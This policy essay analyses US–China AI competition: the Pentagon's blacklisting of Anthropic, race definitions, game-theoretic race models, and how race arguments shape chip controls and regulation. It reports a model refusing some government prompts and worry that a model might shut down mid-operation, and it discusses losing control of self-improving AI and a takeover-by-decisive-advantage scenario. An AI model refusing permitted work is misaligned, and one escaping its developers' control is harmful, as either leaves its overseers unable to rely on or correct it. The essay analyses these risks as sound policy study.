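On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely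 because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

The courts disagreed partly about whether a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail in combat. The California record is strong evidence against deliberate interference. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

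A model's training can still lead it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of the government one. At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the same is true of every supplier's models, so it makes more sense to test them all than to exclude one company.

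The appeals court also gave great weight to the defence secretary's judgement. In April, when it refused to suspend the designation, it contrasted one company's financial losses with the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials, including former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, have warned that the September ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that falls out of favour.

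The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but not immediately. In September, more than six months after the ban, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. Since the ban, the administration has also sought more control over other suppliers. A presidential memorandum in June barred companies from altering models in military use without approval, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026). Michael later threatened to use export controls against labs that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*).

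"Execution-led" therefore describes defence less accurately than the civilian economy. Anthropic still decided what to build, but the government tried to dictate the terms of use and imposed penalties on the company that went well beyond the contract they were negotiating.

### Could a Chinese company refuse?

There is no well-documented case of a Chinese AI company refusing the PLA on safety grounds and challenging the consequences in court. Companies may rarely object, or may do so privately. A company can choose not to bid on public tenders, but many have good reasons to bid. McFaul and colleagues mention better profit margins than in the civilian market, government subsidies and a stronger reputation. The notices show that such rewards attract suppliers, but not what happens when officials want a particular company and it declines.

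The fine on Alibaba and the reported controls on DeepSeek's investors and staff give some indication of the Chinese state's power over civilian companies. DeepSeek had not defied anyone, so officials can evidently gain considerable influence over a valuable company without a public dispute. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, which would make it hard to refuse a surveillance request on legal grounds.

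A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would probably comply or negotiate quietly, though this is an inference from cases outside defence. Washington also used severe pressure, so the clearest difference is what a company can do afterwards. Anthropic criticised the government publicly, kept selling to other customers and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company would have much less chance of doing the same.

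### Does either force field AI faster?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that China's system is built to spread technology through its armed forces, and that the Pentagon could overtake it by learning and updating faster. It found no single Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's pace-setting projects, though state-directed projects and competitions serve a similar purpose. This account of how the two systems work is plausible, but it does not measure their speed.

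A fair comparison would need the time from military request to first operational use for similar systems in both countries, which neither government publishes. The Chinese notices record contract awards, which may come long before delivery or lead to nothing usable. More information is available about American systems, but much of it comes from officials promoting their own programmes.

Evidence of the use of a commercial frontier model in war is clearer for the United States, while evidence of a broad supplier base, at least for small contracts, is clearer for China. This does not establish which military is adopting AI faster, and the answer may differ between drones, targeting software and office tools.

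Slow approval could also erase the American military's advantage in models. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones, while ChatGPT took almost nine months to reach GenAI.mil. If the PLA could approve a new Chinese model within weeks, its staff might have tools as good as their American counterparts', even though American labs were ahead.

### The safety cost of measuring speed

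Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may not do what people intend. He ordered officials to measure deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and effect. Effect on missions is a sensible measure but is harder to measure than use or speed. A manager whose project depends on these figures has a reason to release a system early and less reason to spend time looking for faults.

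The number of models adds to the difficulty. If each of the eight suppliers cleared in May released a major model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 to assess each year, with at most 30 days for each. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. The June memorandum made reliable and controllable AI one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to the task.

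Kane and Chaudhry also cite a test in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test predates current models and did not involve military targeting, so these percentages are a poor guide to errors in Maven. Their concern about *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, depends less on which model is used. A list of targets with precise coordinates can look authoritative even when an entry is wrong.

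Hurried human review may miss such errors. One thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target. If 1% of the targets were wrong, the teams would need to find ten errors. The military has not published enough about its reviews in Iran to show how much time reviewers had.

Delay can also lead to deaths if troops have to use worse tools or wait for a known fault to be fixed. Kane and Chaudhry agree that removing many old barriers is overdue, but they object that untested systems may also slow adoption, because operators will avoid systems they do not trust. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends pairing each waiver with continuous testing, and recording how long it takes both to install a new update and to withdraw a faulty one.

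## What makes a competition a race

Two armed forces can both hurry to adopt AI without being in a race. In the strict sense, a race has identifiable runners, a shared goal, a finish line that settles who got there first, and a prize that goes mainly to the winner. Without a finish line, a lead is only a position on a given day. If the runner-up gains nearly as much as the winner, nobody has much reason to take risks to go faster.

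*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) stresses that a race has a finish line. It says "there is no GDP race" because no level of national output ends the comparison between economies. It also defines racing by motive, so a country races to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to get there before others. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. A company that builds quickly to serve waiting customers is not racing in this sense.

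In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other, and the build-up can last for decades without a winner. Commercial rivals compete for the same customers, but several can make a profit, and a late entrant can overtake the pioneer. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a "platform race", in which companies compete to have developers build on their technology and the contest continues for as long as people use the technology. Graylin thinks Washington treats AI as an arms race or a sprint to a benchmark, while China increasingly competes over platforms and applications.

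### Nuclear weapons, 5G and AGI

The race to build the atomic bomb had a clear finish line, which the United States crossed with its first test in July 1945. It was less clear who was racing, because fear of a German bomb had helped to start the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. Winning gave the United States a large advantage, but its monopoly lasted just four years, as Graylin points out, and did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own weapons. The two countries then entered an arms race with no finish line.

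The competition over fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks had most of the features of a race, but the main rewards were not reserved for whoever finished first. It had many identifiable competitors, and launch dates gave them something like a finish line. South Korean operators and the American company Verizon launched services within hours of each other in April 2019, and launching a few hours earlier brought very little benefit. Companies such as Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm shared the larger rewards, which came from patents and equipment sales.

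Every premise is open to dispute in the case of AGI. American labs are competing to build it, but it is less clear that governments are. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved between labs and countries, and many leading models had open weights. Some of this evidence has weakened, for example because of the reported travel controls on DeepSeek's staff. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They also pointed out that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

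American and Chinese developers may not share a goal either. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, although DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. Because AGI has no agreed test, one lab could claim to have reached it and its rivals could disagree. The prize matters most to the argument that AI is a race, since people who make that argument usually expect the winner to gain lasting power over everyone else.

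### The strongest case that AI is a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out, without endorsing it, the argument that AI could provide one:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress.
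2. Each generation of AI builds the next one faster. The first lab to reach this point pulls away from rivals that still depend on people.
3. The leading country uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as missile defences or cyberattacks that could disable a rival's nuclear forces.
4. It then stops all other AI programmes by force or threat, which makes its position permanent.

A small lead can grow in this way even if the follower moves along the same path. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If AI capability doubles every six months on some measure, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, capability doubles three times in those three months, and the leader's systems are eight times as capable. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, therefore thinks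 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Rendall and colleagues say the process has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

In this example, the follower starts its own acceleration three months after the leader. The leader has to turn its better AI into military power within those three months, or find a way to hold the follower back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds two conditions. The jump in military capability must be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because the winner can't dominate a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

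### Could rivals catch up?

A country that falls behind can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A government that expected a rival to gain world domination within months might even attack the rival's data centres.

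Defenders of the race argument reply that AI could improve a lab's security as well as a rival's hacking. They add that a stolen model would soon be out of date if the leader's systems were improving every month, and that the thief would still need enough chips to run it. A government might also hesitate to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, especially while superintelligence remained theoretical. These are reasons why catching up might fail, but the race argument holds only if every method of catching up fails at the critical time.

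Military power also depends on physical production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it unlikely that AI advances will quickly bring military dominance, partly because armed forces need large numbers of weapons such as drones. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception because they do not require new factories. A country also wins nothing if no one controls its AI. The faster AI improves itself, the less time its developers have to check that it still does what they intend, so the acceleration that could create a decisive advantage also makes losing control of the AI more likely.

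Another objection is that no threshold marks victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a long series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. One can reply that a country wins by being the first to get far enough ahead of the other, rather than by reaching a fixed level. The competition would then still be a race in theory, but nobody knows how large a lead would be enough. A government that accepted this reply could not tell when it was safe to slow down, because any lead might be too small.

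Competition in AI could become a race if automated research accelerated sharply and the leader kept control of its systems and overcame its rivals' defences before they caught up. Current gaps between American and Chinese models do not show whether this will happen, because those gaps arose while people still did much of the research.

### Several contests at once

Chan sees Chinese companies competing in efficiency, adoption and physical integration. On efficiency, he notes that storing a model's numbers less precisely can halve the memory it needs. He uses adoption to mean mainly worldwide use, which Chinese companies encourage by giving models away and selling related services. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones and robots. ByteDance and ZTE, for example, have launched a phone on which an AI assistant operates other apps for its owner.

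Chorzempa told the Hoover Institution in October 2026 that there were three races, for frontier capabilities, domestic diffusion and international diffusion. In Chan's list, adoption is close to international diffusion, and physical integration is largely a form of domestic diffusion. Efficiency has no direct equivalent in Chorzempa's list, although it helps in all three races.

| Contest | Sign of being ahead | Would being first bring a lasting prize? |
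|---|---|---|
| Frontier capabilities | Having the best model | Only if the lead became decisive |
| Efficiency | Getting similar results from less compute | Probably not, because rivals can copy published methods |
| Domestic diffusion, including physical integration | Businesses use AI widely and productively | No, because every country that adopts AI can benefit |
| International diffusion | Other countries build on its models | Partly, if changing supplier is expensive |

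Only the contest for the frontier could plausibly give the winner nearly everything. Arriving early also helps somewhat in international diffusion, since companies that have built on one country's models and cloud services may not want to rebuild. But switching open-weight models can be easy, as the Ugandan developer of Sunflower showed by moving from Qwen to Gemma. A country can also lead in one contest while trailing in another, so there is no single answer to who is winning.

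Someone who believes in decisive advantage can accept all of this and still say the frontier matters most. If superintelligence gave one country control over the rest, a rival's lead in robots or model downloads would not protect that rival. The several-races view therefore describes present competition better than it refutes the race argument.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. It has five variables:

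- **Number of teams (*n*).** Every team is trying to build the first powerful AI.
- **Capability (*c*).** Each team draws its skill at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- **Safety (*s*).** Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c − s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.
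- **Enmity (*e*).** A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, so at the maximum enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The model predicts the teams' choices by finding a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take the case in which teams do not know even their own capability. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε/n*. The gain and the cost balance when

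*s = μ / (e × n)*

and teams choose complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a maximum capability of 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
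| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The researchers were surprised to find that giving teams more information can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, has neither reason. Adding teams usually makes the outcome worse, but it can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

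These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so it presupposes a race and cannot show that one exists. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage, although a safer AI may be easier to sell. In the model, all teams feel the same enmity, and none can sign an agreement, stop work or learn from a rival's accident.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for moving too fast. A lab gains from beating its rivals to the prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of compute they devote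 to research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

Removing the prize before the second reason closes more than 90% of the difference in risk. On average across both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, its average share falls to 44%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario, and set the labs' responsiveness to the prize so that they would devote half their compute to research. The prize's share therefore depends partly on these assumptions. The distinction is still useful because labs could go faster than is good for them collectively even if being first brought no special reward.

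### A two-country game

A simpler game shows why belief in a winner-takes-all prize matters. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but holding back alone is the worst outcome. A's choice therefore depends on the probability, *p*, that it gives to B's restraint:

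*A's expected payoff from holding back = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p*

*A's expected payoff from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p*

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country would gain by changing course alone.

Now suppose A believes the winner takes all, and values racing against a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* from holding back for any probability *p*, so trust no longer helps, and A races even if it is certain that B will hold back. If B thinks the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 2 although both could have had 4.

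Much of the academic disagreement is about which payoffs are right. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning country. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The worse racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust the countries need to hold back.

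Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs to reflect the dangers of racing and their doubts about decisive advantage. In their version, a country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing never leaves a country worse off than restraint, and it does better on average if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further arguments that cooperation brings extra benefits and that a country can influence what its rival does.

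*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a variable, *W*, between 0 and 1. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and *1 − W* if it loses safely. The paper sets the safety level of a racing country at 0.85. If this means an 85% chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, even a country certain to win the race can expect only 0.85. Two equally capable countries that both hold back can each expect *1 − W/2*, which is more than 0.85 if *W* is below 0.3. A country that expects the loser to do almost as well as the winner should therefore prefer mutual restraint, even if it doesn't care about its rival.

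*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, pausing always makes a country less secure, so both countries race. But the formula leaves out the danger of the AI itself, which gives a government that fears losing control of its own systems a reason to hold back. A government that ignores this danger may still behave as the model predicts.

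Treating each country as a single player also simplifies the problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In the United States, companies decide how fast to build frontier models, so Washington could not slow development just by deciding to. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals slow down only partially.

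### How belief in a race can produce one

In the trust dilemma, a small change in belief can change the outcome. Suppose countries A and B each think there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both hold back. An alarming report then lowers A's estimate to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A begins to race. B notices, lowers its own estimate and races too. Even if the report was wrong about B when it appeared, B's behaviour now seems to confirm it.

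A change in beliefs about the prize can have the same effect, even if trust stays the same. If A's leaders become convinced that the winner takes all, their payoffs change from the first set to the second, and they race regardless of what B does. B may still prefer mutual restraint, but it can no longer expect restraint from A. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe both routes. They say a country that races may persuade its rival that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible, making the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold.

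The United States and China can end up in a race without either announcing one. American companies build large data centres partly to serve paying customers, but Chinese officials could interpret the construction as preparation for superintelligence. Officials in Washington could likewise interpret China's plans to spread AI through its factories as mobilisation.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such estimates could lead a cautious government to take a large risk. Suppose US leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will go ahead. If they thought China was less intent on building one and put that chance at 5%, they would decide not to, even though the technology was the same.

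A warning about a rival does not always create the danger it describes. A country that holds back while its rival is determined to race gets the worst payoff in the game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic because each country's choice affects the other's.

Repeated dealings can help countries build trust. Graylin recommends starting with cooperation and then responding in kind to what the other side does. This works only if there is a next round, so it offers least protection to a country that expects the winner to gain permanent control. Even then, inspections could help by showing each side whether the other was holding back. The inspections would not need to be perfect, because in the two-country game each side needs only a two-thirds chance that the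 other will comply. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to detect because it would need enormous data centres. But companies already use enormous data centres for commercial AI, so inspectors would have to know what was running inside them.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how close a rival is can make a team less careful, but in the trust dilemma, evidence that a rival is holding back makes restraint safer. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such talks are more likely to prevent a race if they cover safeguards and limits on development than if each side mainly learns how advanced the other's AI is.

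## Race arguments in American AI policy

American politicians and executives began to describe AI as a race with China in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, gives an early example of the idea being used to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the misuse of users' data and said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

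### From the 2021 commission to "Winning the Race"

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, gave the idea of a race official weight. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete with China. It recommended more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

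Under President Biden, senior officials increasingly saw the contest with China as a race to AGI. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to Transformer, they adopted the view that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Democrats also spoke of rivalry in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warning in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. In his farewell address, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

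Schumer and Biden both supported some regulation of AI. Schumer was introducing a plan for AI legislation, and Biden said in the same address that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

President Trump kept the race argument but used it to remove requirements on AI developers. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The Republican Party had promised to revoke the order in its 2024 platform, so R1 cannot have caused the decision, but David Sacks, then the AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump had been right. Six months later the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which opened by saying the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

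Some of Trump's advisers did not think AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology. Officials who doubted a winner-takes-all race used the language of a race to repeal some safety rules that officials who took the idea seriously had favoured, so belief in such a race does not by itself lead to deregulation.

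### Chip export controls

A race argument can cause a decision, or supporters can use it to justify something they already wanted. It is more likely to be a cause if officials made the argument first, if the decision would make little sense without it, and if policy changes when the argument changes.

The chip controls of October 2022 meet the first two conditions. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the controls to a few officials who had worked together at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked on Schmidt's commission. The controls cost American chipmakers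 sales in China, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry.

The official reasons for the chip export controls were narrower than winning a race. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Fear of AGI may have motivated some of the officials involved, but the wave of interest that followed ChatGPT can't explain the controls because it came after them.

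Since then policy has moved in both directions:

- **October 2023.** The Biden administration extended the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the original limits.
- **January to May 2025.** Biden's officials issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in their last week in office. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.
- **April to August 2025.** Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again in July and took a share of the revenue in August.
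- **December 2025.** Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 on similar terms.
- **November 2026.** The Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres.

Both sides of the argument over relaxation said they wanted to win. If winning means building AGI first, the United States should deny China chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. If it means making the world depend on American technology, American companies should sell as many chips as they can. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Policy loosened as officials who held the second view gained influence, which fits the third condition. But motives that have little to do with a race could also explain the relaxation, namely the wish for revenue and for calmer relations with Beijing.

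The Commerce Department's new rule, issued on 16 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also need extra licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. The department's stated aim, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced "Super Intelligence" models.

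Rivalry with China explains the rule's purpose better than its timing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that called the rule "long-awaited" and linked it to the Huang affair.

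The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomatic concerns delayed a measure that the race argument had long supported, until a scandal led Commerce to act.

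### Overriding state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by individual states as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. That month Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European-style regulations". But the Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

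Republicans tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to override state AI laws (Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025)), and Trump signed his order against state laws a month later. The proposals have since become less one-sided. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

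Meanwhile, states have kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state.

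The state laws mainly require firms to publish, report and submit to audits. Complying costs money but would not obviously delay a new model by months. A federal power to block releases could delay one much longer, so a legislator concerned only with speed would have reason to prefer the state laws to the Senate draft.

The race with China looks more like a justification for overriding state AI laws than the cause, since a company that operates in all 50 states would prefer one set of rules even if China had no AI industry. Opponents of deregulation also invoke the rivalry with China. *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that public trust is a strategic necessity because America has to persuade people to adopt AI, while China can compel them. It cites surveys in which most people said they would be more willing to trust AI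 if laws governed its use.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to continue, though the election result could also lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Data centres and power

In a Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass, the institution's China director, said the Trump administration often cites the AI race to explain its drive for more energy and lighter regulation. He played a recording of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

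Trump had campaigned on producing more oil and gas, and rivalry in AI gave him another reason to do so. Support for data centres also predates the Action Plan. Six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order offering federal land for large AI data centres, partly on grounds of national security. Trump later replaced it with his own order on permits. The race argument may have helped persuade both presidents to offer land and faster reviews, but companies already had commercial reasons to build.

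Concern about China can also support energy policies very different from the administration's. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, concluded from China's advantage in electricity that American companies should work harder on efficiency and that the United States needs new sources of steady, carbon-free power.

The argument has had less success with people who live near proposed sites. Edelman described local opposition to data centres over their size, their water use and the few jobs they create. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded policy group American Edge Project, has alleged that a coordinated Chinese propaganda effort is trying to turn Americans against data centres. Even if such an effort exists, it may not be why residents object.

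Edelman generally thinks the race is more a "rationalization of policy" in Washington, mostly after the fact, than the main motive for it. He thinks American politics responds well to a competitor, as it did to the Soviet Union, and recalled that even rural broadband policy acquired a China element. He said the idea of a race is more deeply built into policy in Beijing.

This is an experienced official's judgement, not a systematic study, but it fits energy policy and the attempts to override state laws well. It fits the 2022 chip controls poorly, because they hurt American companies and there would have been no reason to impose them without a rival to hold back.

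### How companies use the argument

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. In the submissions, which Abiri quotes at length, companies linked China to policies they wanted. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state-level AI rules could weaken competitiveness and national security, and proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and links it to every proposal, including wider rights to train models on copyrighted work.

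Google said policy would decide the outcome of a "global AI competition" and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also supported American dominance, but put more weight on the government's ability to assess powerful models quickly. It warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough electricity.

The clearest disagreement is between Anthropic and Nvidia:

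| | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| How America wins | It builds powerful AI before China does | It shares its technology with the world |
| Chip controls | Tighten them | Calls them "misguided" |
| Commercial interest | Chinese rivals would have less compute | It could sell more chips |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he proposed that democracies scale up AI together, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for political reform. Nvidia also appeals to American leadership, but it argues against restricting chip sales. Each company's position matches its commercial interest, which is a reason for caution but not proof that either is wrong. Because they disagree, an official who accepts the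 need to beat China still has to decide which policy would do it.

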